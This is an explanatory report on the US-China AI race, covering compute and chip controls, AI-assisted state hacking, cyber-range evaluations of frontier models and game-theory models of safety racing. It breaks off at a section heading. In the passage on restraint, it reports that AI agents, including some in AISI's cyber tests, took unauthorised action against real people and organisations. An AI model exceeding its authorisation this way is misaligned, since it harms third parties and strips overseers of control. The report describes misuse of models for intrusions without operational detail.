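The United States could also lose its lead by accident. The measured gap changes abruptly with each release, and a government that believed it had a six-month lead might learn from one Chinese model that it had only two months. Such a surprise is less likely for now because Chinese developers release their models quickly, but Anthropic says they seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private. Speeding up again wouldn't produce a better model immediately, because large training runs take weeks or months. A sensible plan would therefore keep some lead in reserve.

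### If AI speeds up its own development

These estimates assume that a month brings roughly the same amount of progress whenever it happens. Recursive self-improvement would change that. As an invented example, suppose American models doubled the speed of American research while Chinese companies, with weaker models, continued at the old speed. After six months the Americans would have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace, and a lead of 6.5 months would have grown to 12.5 months, measured at that pace.

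Chinese developers would speed up too once they had models as good, but by then the Americans might have moved on to something even faster. The AI Futures Project, for example, puts the time from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything at 18 months. Even an ordinary lead of 6.5 months would cover more than a third of that period.

Coding matters most here because AI research is mostly software work. According to ChinaTalk, coding is also where China appears to have gained the most from following the United States and come closest to matching it. A general index could therefore overstate the American lead in the one skill that would start this process.

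The size of the American lead affects which kind of slowdown is safe. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing companies to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Chinese developers are about seven to nine months behind. If China had no such rule, its researchers could be using models about as good as those available to American researchers, or slightly better. The Americans would still have more compute, but they would lose the extra speed that better models provide. The AI Futures Project favours the rule partly because it slows progress most when progress would otherwise be fastest. The rule would be much safer if China adopted it too.

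### Chip sales, smuggling and the allies

All of these estimates assume that China remains short of compute. IFP has projected how much compute each country would add in 2026 under different chip policies, according to Astral Codex Ten. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. If the countries' total stocks eventually reached these ratios, the formula above would give leads from compute alone of about 16, 11 and 3 months. On these figures, chip policy could change the lead far more than halving American compute would.

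Legal sales have done less damage than that projection suggests, because Beijing has held its companies back from buying the H200. 80,000 Hours reports that the companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that the export rules don't cover.

Chip smuggling continues despite prosecutions. Anthropic cites a case in which American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. In another case, smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. But enforcement can work. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. According to Astral Codex Ten, the American bureau that enforces the controls has had about $50 million a year for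 its work on chips.

Renting has been the largest channel through which Chinese companies get access to advanced American chips. American law long covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet, so Chinese companies rented the best Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. ByteDance also uses a cluster in Norway, a NATO ally.

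The Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, maker of the GLM models, has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. It also cites a Bloomberg report of unused computing capacity in the region. If both reports are right, the new rules are already having an effect, though a few weeks of evidence can't show how long it will last. Chinese companies may find other hosts. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, but Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT is about a twenty-fifth as fast as Nvidia's Rubin at low-precision operations.

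The United States can't maintain this shortage alone. The Dutch government has to keep China from buying ASML's most advanced machines, and Anthropic argues that the allies should also restrict older machines and their maintenance. High-speed memory is another weak point for China. Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026 and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. South Korea is a leading supplier of this memory, so its enforcement matters almost as much as America's. Countries that host data centres also have to find out who is really renting the chips.

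Chip controls also limit what China can do with copied models. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an expert argues that the United States probably can't stop distillation completely, so it should deny Chinese companies the American compute they need for the rest of training and for serving customers. Enforcing the controls would cost allied countries' companies business, and their governments may be less willing to do it if Washington itself is selling chips to China, as it has been prepared to do with the H200.

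## How AI changes the balance in cyber operations

A lead of a few months could matter soonest in cyber operations, where the weapon is software. Once a developer has trained a model that is good at finding software flaws, a government with access can run as many copies as it has chips for. Defenders benefit too. Anthropic says that with access to its Mythos Preview model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. An attacker who had such a model first could have kept the bugs secret and looked for the ones worth exploiting.

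A state that pulls ahead has good reason to keep quiet, because an unknown software flaw stays useful until the software's maker finds it. Its rivals may learn of their disadvantage only after losing data. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). A spy agency that made such a codebreaking discovery itself would likewise be unlikely to publish it.

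### What each government accuses the other of

In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and their Five Eyes partners published an advisory on a Chinese hacking group code-named Volt Typhoon. The group had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. These were odd targets for ordinary spying, and the agencies concluded that the group was pre-positioning itself, or securing access in advance so that it could disrupt services in a crisis or war.

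Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, collects intelligence. In a joint advisory in August 2025, the United States and twelve other countries described its intrusions into telecoms networks around the world. LB.ua's *NYT* (2026) adds that the group has been accused of compromising the FBI's wiretapping systems, which would help Beijing learn whom the bureau was watching.

The operations have continued. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) describes a campaign that used hijacked internet-connected devices to target key industries and federal agencies for years. In August 2026, the Justice Department and the FBI seized web domains that supported two hacking platforms, which they attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group they call QTFY.

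China denies all of this and makes similar accusations. The day after the seizures, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said the American statement lacked evidence and that the world regarded the United States as its largest "hacking empire" (Feng, *China rejects US cyber smear*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026). Lin accused the NSA of attacking China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time, and of preparing there for large-scale sabotage. China's Ministry of State Security had said in October 2025 that it had solid proof of the attack. Lin also called on both countries to take the lead in observing international rules in cyberspace (*US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head*, Global Times, 2026).

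Outsiders can't check much of the evidence on either side. The advisories on the two Typhoon groups are stronger evidence than one government's word because agencies from several countries signed them, although those agencies are allies and share intelligence. The US government doesn't deny spying. In December 2026, when asked about Chinese espionage, President Trump said, "We spy on China, they spy on us," and added that he thought Americans were better at it.

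Access to a network is useful for both spying and sabotage, so a defender who finds an intruder in a power company can't be sure which the intruder intended. AI makes this security dilemma worse because even tools that Americans consider defensive look threatening to Beijing. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen didn't allege that anyone had used either model against China. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst, quoted by Anthropic, had already compared Mythos Preview to "a fully automatic Gatling gun" in the hands of a rival while China was still sharpening swords.

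### AI in real intrusions

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in for only a handful of decisions. Few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its work. Anthropic published few technical details, which makes its percentages hard to verify.

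By the summer of 2026, Chinese operators were combining American and Chinese models. In June, researchers at the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong holding victims' source code and operators' logs, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). The operators had used Claude Code and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Their targets were government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, and financial firms in Europe, Australia and Asia. They had got only as far as reconnaissance against the United States. Anthropic can close an account when it detects such use, but DeepSeek can't cut off people who run its open-weight model on their own servers.

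In July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 published Artex, a free program for testing an organisation's defences. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and Artex has an AI model turn it into commands and run them. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* says that the developer is a Chinese engineer and that hackers adapted Artex for attacks. The developer took it down on 8 October, but copies and a paid version still circulate, according to an FBI warning described in Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*. Artex has no model of its own, and attackers mostly connect it to Chinese ones, especially DeepSeek's Flash line, which is capable, cheap and weakly safeguarded.

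On 13 November, the FBI warned of AI-driven cyberattacks operating at "machine speed". By then, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, and some intruders had gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Attackers had also stolen the personal details of about 67,000 people from South Korean companies. The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026) reports that after compromising one cloud backup service, intruders tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers.

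CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) followed on 30 November, after the agency had responded to "numerous" incidents involving Artex and similar tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, as well as at the CIA, the FBI and the federal courts. These breaches involved several kinds of attack, and nobody has shown that AI tools were behind all of them. Canada, South Korea and the European Commission also reported AI-assisted attacks. Firms that help victims recover told Reuters they had seen between 30 and 100 per cent more breaches over the past month than a year earlier.

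On 4 December The New York Times reported that American officials thought hackers linked to China had most likely carried out some of these breaches with Artex, including those at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. According to LB.ua, specialists saw signs of Chinese involvement in the hours the hackers worked and the networks they chose. Another group could produce the same signs. Microsoft has seen Salt Typhoon using Artex, but Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* points out that this doesn't establish who broke into the American agencies. It also reports that the CIA system was unclassified and used for analysing public information, and that investigators don't yet know whether the hackers took anything especially sensitive. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the allegations "politically motivated disinformation".

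### Why attackers have had the better of it so far

CISA says that attackers using AI tools still look for the same weaknesses and use the same basic techniques. But they can now work faster and attack more organisations at once. Skilled intruders used to be scarce and spent their time on valuable targets, so a small company with unusual software was fairly safe. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems, a German security firm, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that this protection has gone because an AI agent can examine everyone closely.

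Faster alarms help only to a degree because, as Roth observes, "the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour", and the data may be gone by then. He advises organisations to expose fewer services. Attackers' current tools are fast but noisy, and they easily trigger decoys that defenders set. Most of the official advice is old: install updates promptly, limit what each account can do, and use login methods that a fake website can't capture.

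The autumn's attacks therefore give little reason to value a frontier lead in itself. Attackers used cheap models some way behind the best American ones, mostly against flaws that already had fixes. There are exceptions, such as a previously unknown flaw that Amazon said Chinese hackers may have found with a similar tool, Cairn, while breaking into universities in Asia. But a better American model wouldn't have helped an agency that was slow to install updates. CISA itself has lost many staff to job cuts and has gone almost two years without a Senate-confirmed leader.

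The defender's one real advantage in the longer run is that a software company can search its code for flaws before anyone else sees it. If the company fixes the flaws that the best available model finds, an attacker with the same model has fewer left to exploit. Old software and badly configured networks don't benefit until somebody fixes them.

### Measuring what the models can do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress in two ways, one of which uses shorter, self-contained problems in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each problem, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, that length was about 16 minutes of expert work.

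AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this task length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. At the revised rate, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year, rather than almost threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

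The trend is based on a small number of models, though leaving out any one of them only shifts the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0. The shortage of hard problems is a bigger limitation. AISI had only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure how much further such a model could go. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each problem, so the results understate what someone with a larger budget could do.

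The institute's other measure is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, and AISI usually gives it ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens (a token is a fragment of text).

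In April 2026 an early version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones. A newer version, which AISI reported on in May, completed them in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. By August the best result was 7 of 10. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, later tested GPT-6 Astra on hard problems involving real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, gives the model a score of 86 out of 226, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

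AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a well-run network. They are built with a route to the goal and have no defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. A completed run shows that a model can break into a small, neglected company by itself once it has a way in, but not that it could do the same to a bank with a good security team. However, the incidents at the end of 2026 suggest that neglected networks are common.

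### How far behind the Chinese models are

The US lead over China in general AI models is about seven months, measured by public release. The lead in cyber may be shorter, at least for open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI tested two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short problems as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, it matched a top closed model from almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

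V4 Pro was weaker, especially on the ranges, but much cheaper. At list prices, a full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker may accept a less capable model when about 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with Claude Opus 4.6. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. When V4 Pro occasionally refused a problem, AISI asked again.

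American government tests had found a wider gap. In 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's V3.1 with the best American models and found that it lagged furthest behind in software engineering and cyber. Later that year CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found only a modest improvement over V3.1.

Moonshot released a much stronger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the cyber range The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 problems that asked for a working exploit of a known browser flaw, Kimi K3 never gained full control of what the program runs, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on about 20. Yet Kimi K3 completed all of The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview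 first did.

The 4-to-7-month estimate compares Chinese models with American models from before the April jump. Kimi K3's results suggest that Chinese models will take longer to match Mythos Preview than they took to match its predecessors. But an attacker needs only one success, and can keep rerunning a model that completes the attack once in ten tries.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. To see what a few months are worth, suppose that defenders get a new model first and that it reveals a batch of flaws in systems around the world. Suppose also that they repair half of the remaining systems every 60 days. (Both are invented for illustration.) The share still open after $t$ days is

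$$u(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/60}$$

The middle column below assumes a 30-day month. The last column instead assumes that owners never repair 5 per cent of systems, perhaps because the maker has gone out of business.

| Months before attackers catch up | Share still open | If 5 per cent never get repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 7 | 9 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 10 | 3 per cent | 8 per cent |

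In the simple case, shrinking the gap from ten months to four leaves eight times as many systems vulnerable when attackers get the capability. The early months also matter most. If software makers spend the first two months writing patches, half the systems are still vulnerable after four months, and about 18 per cent after seven.

### Who gets the strongest models first

Developers can give defenders time to prepare by restricting who may use a new model. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, so they could look for flaws in their own software before others had anything similar. People outside the programme benefit too, since anyone who updates Firefox, for example, gets the fixes.

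Among the allies, Britain has the clearest early access. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview before its release and later received the newer version. In their joint work on Kimi K3, the British and American institutes compared it with versions of American models that had their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which turns such findings into advice for businesses. Other allies get some of this information secondhand. Under a May 2026 agreement, for example, AISI and its Australian counterpart collaborate on testing methods and share research findings.

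British officials may test Mythos Preview and learn what it can do months before the country's grid operators and water companies can use it to repair their own systems. Early access can strengthen the whole alliance only if more of the organisations that own vulnerable networks get it too, but each new user adds another place from which the model's dangerous capabilities could leak.

### Restraint in building, releasing and using

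The case against restraint is strongest in cyber because it is clear what defenders would lose. They need models at least as good as the attackers' to find flaws first, which is why Anthropic worries about a Chinese developer reaching the level of Mythos Preview first. Parrack thinks the US could also use its compute advantage for defence, because with nine times China's compute it could run several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. Those defenders would help search code and monitor networks, but they wouldn't get hospitals to replace old equipment, and attackers can concentrate on the hospitals that still use it.

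But a new offensive capability may not stay with its developers. Parrack himself calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal or copy the models, and doubts that developers are on course to keep out a determined state. Khaleej Times cites a Financial Times report from December that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remain vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that the assessments came from the Rand Corporation, a research organisation without access to Anthropic's systems, and that Anthropic keeps many of its defences secret. Distillation is slower than theft but can pass on some of the same skills. Sometimes operators don't need to steal or copy a model, as when those in Hong Kong used Claude Code as customers.

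A capable model may also act outside its orders. Companies' own agents did so several times in 2026, and AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. If a government's attack agent strayed into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would have no reason to believe it was an accident.

How much these dangers matter depends on the kind of restraint. Restraint in *building* means developing stronger models more slowly, as Amodei proposes. It delays the defenders' next tool, and it is a bad choice if Chinese developers continue at full speed. But in the illustration above, the share of systems still vulnerable when attackers catch up depends on the gap between the two sides, not on how fast both are moving. If Chinese progress slowed along with American progress, defenders would lose no preparation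 time. They might even gain some, because each stronger model reveals more flaws, and repair teams still working through the last batch will take longer than 60 days to fix half of the next. Rushed repairs can also cause outages.

Restricting a model's release harms defenders much less than holding back its development. The developer can build the model, give it to people who will use it to fix vulnerabilities, and withhold it from everyone else for several months. This is close to what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The developer loses revenue, and organisations outside the chosen group temporarily have weaker tools than those inside it. The approach also works only while rivals remain behind. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, withholding the American one from ordinary defenders protects nobody. American developers can delay that point only by making their models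 harder to steal and distil.

Restraint in *using* a capability is mainly up to governments. Washington could, for instance, decide not to plant access in Chinese power and water systems, and no American developer would have to slow down. Washington would, however, give up a means of retaliation that some people think helps deter China from using Volt Typhoon's access. But using software flaws for attack also leaves American and allied networks exposed, because an agency that wants to keep exploiting a flaw can't tell the software's maker about it. When finding a flaw took a rare expert years, the agency could reasonably hope that no one else would find it for a while. That hope is much weaker now that Chinese models are only months behind American ones.

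## What models of races say about safety investment

If Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones, every week that an American developer spends on safety work could use up part of a small lead. Whether the developer spends that time depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Economists study such choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their models show what has to be true for competition to reduce safety investment, but they can't show how real companies behave.

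### A game with two players

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the basic mechanism. Two developers are racing to build a powerful AI system, and each must choose to be careful or fast.

- A developer gets 100 if it wins, $L$ if its rival wins, and 0 if there is a disaster.
- The chance of disaster is 5 per cent if both are careful, 20 per cent if one is fast, and 30 per cent if both are.
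- If there is no disaster, a fast developer beats a careful one 80 per cent of the time. Two careful developers have even chances, and so do two fast ones.

A developer can therefore expect

$$(1-p)\,[\,100w + L(1-w)\,]$$

where $p$ is the chance of disaster and $w$ is the developer's chance of winning if no disaster happens. Two careful developers, for example, each expect $0.95 \times 50 = 47.5$ when $L$ is 0.

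| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if $L = 0$ | Payoff if $L = 60$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 47.5 | 76 |
| Fast | Careful | 64 | 73.6 |
| Careful | Fast | 16 | 54.4 |
| Fast | Fast | 35 | 56 |

When $L$ is 0, losing the race is as bad as a disaster, and going fast gives a developer a higher expected payoff whatever its rival does. Both developers therefore go fast. Each then has an expected payoff of 35, compared with 47.5 if neither went fast, and a disaster is six times as likely. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Jervis used to describe rivalry between states.

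When $L$ is 60, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare alone. A developer does best by being careful if its rival is careful (76 against 73.6) and fast if its rival is fast (56 against 54.4). Mutual care and mutual haste can therefore both last, because neither developer gains by switching alone. If a developer is unsure what its rival will do, it does best by being careful when it sees at least a 40 per cent chance that the rival will be. Experiments with people and language models can test whether real players choose this way.

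With these numbers, rushing is always the better choice if $L$ is below about 52. Above about 66, care is always better. The technology is equally dangerous at every value of $L$, so fear of the rival's victory drives the race. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" implies that $L$ is close to 0, while Graylin's view that AI will be a set of products anyone can copy implies a much higher value. Their disagreement about whether the race has a finish line therefore leads to different predictions of how much safety work developers will do.

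### What makes developers hurry

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets developers choose how much safety to give up, instead of only whether to be careful or fast. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system then succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and $1 - e$ to every other team, so $e$ measures the enmity between them. On that scale, the first version of the game above has an enmity of 1 and the second 0.4.

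Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of $n$ teams cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at

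$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, maximum enmity and $\mu = 1$, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a disaster is as likely as not. Halving the enmity brings back full safety. The result also depends on $\mu$, which represents how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If ability hardly matters, the teams take no precautions at all.

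Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, splits the incentive to hurry into three parts:

- **Discounting.** A developer would rather have its profits sooner.
- **Shared hazard.** A catastrophe would destroy its competitors' businesses too, so it bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates.
- **The contest.** Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize.

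Gan's model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable, and a slower pace gives safety researchers more time to learn. A developer accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard (the monthly rate of catastrophe, added up over the period) by at least

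$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of developers, $r$ the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ the strength of the link between arriving early and winning, and $\pi$ the prize's share of everything at stake. In Gan's main example, with three developers, discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points to this hurdle, shared hazard 0.5 and the contest 7.5, or about 8.3 in all. Under one rule for all three, the hurdle would be only 0.25, because the prize goes to one of them however slowly they all move.

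In the model, the three racing developers get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The common rule that best serves their joint interests would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 per cent. If the rule could delay them by at most 12 months, the low end of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, the chance would still be 47 per cent.

These figures illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan notes that median estimates of the danger in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent. He also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to match that assumption. The contest's large share is therefore mostly what is left after accounting for discounting and shared hazard.

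How much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule the contest explains also depends on whether it is removed before or after shared hazard. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap, but removing it second closes only 39 per cent. The average of these estimates falls from 65 to 44 per cent when Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, and shared hazard becomes the larger cause. It is a more robust finding that the contest and shared hazard reinforce each other, because a developer that ignores most of the danger it creates for others will take bigger risks for the same prize.

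Delay helps in this model because safety knowledge accumulates with time. If safety researchers learned nothing, a slower pace would only lengthen everyone's exposure to dangerous systems, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Mowshowitz's complaint that Amodei takes the success of safety work for granted therefore also applies to models like Gan's.

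### Whether greater danger slows the race

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows when rivals would slow down by themselves to avoid a disaster. In its model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed $g$. A disaster is possible only when at least one firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate $\alpha$ and shrinks with its rival's at rate $\beta$.

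For firms that start level with each other on the safety line, the outcome depends on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single rate $\lambda$:

- If $\lambda$ is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, permanent pacing can't last.
- If $\lambda$ is between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and pacing can each last.
- If $\lambda$ is above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing can last and constant racing can't.

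In one example, $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they aren't in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Other people bear much of the harm, but the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the rest of society, they would find it easier to pace.

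The middle range resembles the stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm slightly ahead of its rival when the danger is 0.9. If the rival will also slow down once it catches up, the two firms can settle into permanent safety. If the rival will always race, the leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit by slowing temporarily, against 0.3448 by racing at once. That difference of only about 1.5 per cent is enough to make the leader race. Above the upper boundary, the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows down.

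More danger therefore helps restraint in this model, as do faster safety progress and more patient firms. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Two players are close to deploying AGI, and the first to deploy takes most or all of the prize. Deployment costs $I$. It is safe with probability $\pi$ (here a measure of safety, not of Gan's prize), and otherwise it costs each player $D$. If the winner takes everything and the prize is worth $V$, the player that deploys and the player that waits can expect

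$$\text{deploy: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad \text{wait: } -(1-\pi)D$$

A player faces the same expected loss from disaster whether it deploys or lets its rival deploy, so that loss doesn't affect the choice between them. As an invented example, suppose the investment is 10, the chance of safety is 70 per cent and a disaster would set each player back 100. Deploying is then better than waiting if the prize exceeds about 14, but it has a positive expected payoff only if the prize exceeds about 57. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where a player deploys despite expecting a net loss because letting the rival deploy would be worse. If the loss from disaster doubles to 200, the region's upper limit rises to 100 but its lower limit stays the same, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring either player.

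The cancellation depends on Tan's strong assumption that a player who waits gains no safety, because its rival deploys a system just as dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader does reduce the danger by slowing down, because the danger depends on the most advanced system in the world. The two-player game above can reproduce both results. As it stands, being careful against a fast rival lowers the chance of disaster from 30 to 20 per cent, so care is worthwhile when $L$ is above 66. If a second fast developer added nothing to the risk, being careful against a fast rival would never be the better choice unless a rival's win were worth as much as one's own.

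The results also depend on the stage of the race. Tan cites a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which safe development is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. He accepts that result for players who haven't started racing, and applies his own result to the moment when each expects the other to deploy. He also predicts that a smaller disaster, a "warning shot", won't slow the race unless it leads governments to change the rewards. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic later delayed a new model. These delays don't fit the prediction well, but delays of weeks in 2026 are weak evidence of what either company would do one step from AGI.

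In Tan's model, players who distrust each other's safety work have the most reason to hurry. Suppose that, in the example above, a player puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80 per cent and its rival's at 60. By going first it expects to avoid a fifth of the loss from a disaster, or 20, which is more than its investment of 10. The more seriously it takes the danger, the more it wants to go first, and here it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Altman and Musk. Both sides can believe that they are the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

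### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, better information about a rival's progress intensifies a race, though it might seem likely to calm one. The table shows the chance of disaster when ability matters fairly strongly ($\mu = 2$), calculated from their formulas (author's arithmetic).

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
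|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 19 per cent | 23 per cent |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 per cent | 44 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 5 | 1 | 60 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |

When every team knows where the others stand, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to full safety. A leader with a rival close behind therefore cuts its precautions more sharply than it would if it didn't know the rival's position. In the model, teams are always safest when they know nobody's ability, including their own. Knowing only their own ability is generally safer than knowing everyone's, but this can reverse when both enmity and the importance of ability are low. Armstrong and colleagues also caution that secrecy can damage the trust rivals need to reach an agreement.

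Fudenberg and Koh's firms face the opposite problem because they can respond to each other over time. They can sustain pacing with a simple threat. Each firm paces as long as both always have, and races forever once it sees the other race. The threat is weak if racing stays hidden. Suppose a model becomes visible only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead its rival can never close, and it earns higher profits until a disaster happens.

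Pacing fails at low danger however short the lag is, and survives any lag at high danger. In between, it survives only if the lag is below a limit, which can be short. With the same growth rates as before and a constant danger beyond the safety line, reducing the danger from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the longest tolerable lag by about 85 per cent (author's arithmetic from Fudenberg and Koh's formula). The lag matters in practice because American developers often delay releasing their strongest models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten it by reporting on internal progress. This leaves open whether anyone could check Chinese developers in the same way.

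In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can't respond to each other, so information only shows a leader how close its rivals are. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, information also exposes cheating. Real disclosure does both, since an evaluator who confirms that a company is keeping to an agreed pace may also reveal that the company is only weeks ahead.

Tan expects reliable monitoring to help early in a race, when a leader could see that its rival is far from deployment and spend longer on safety. Near the end, monitoring could make the race more dangerous, because the trailing side would see that it was about to lose everything and might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. He therefore wants monitoring combined with a way of sharing the prize.

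### More competitors, and one that holds back alone

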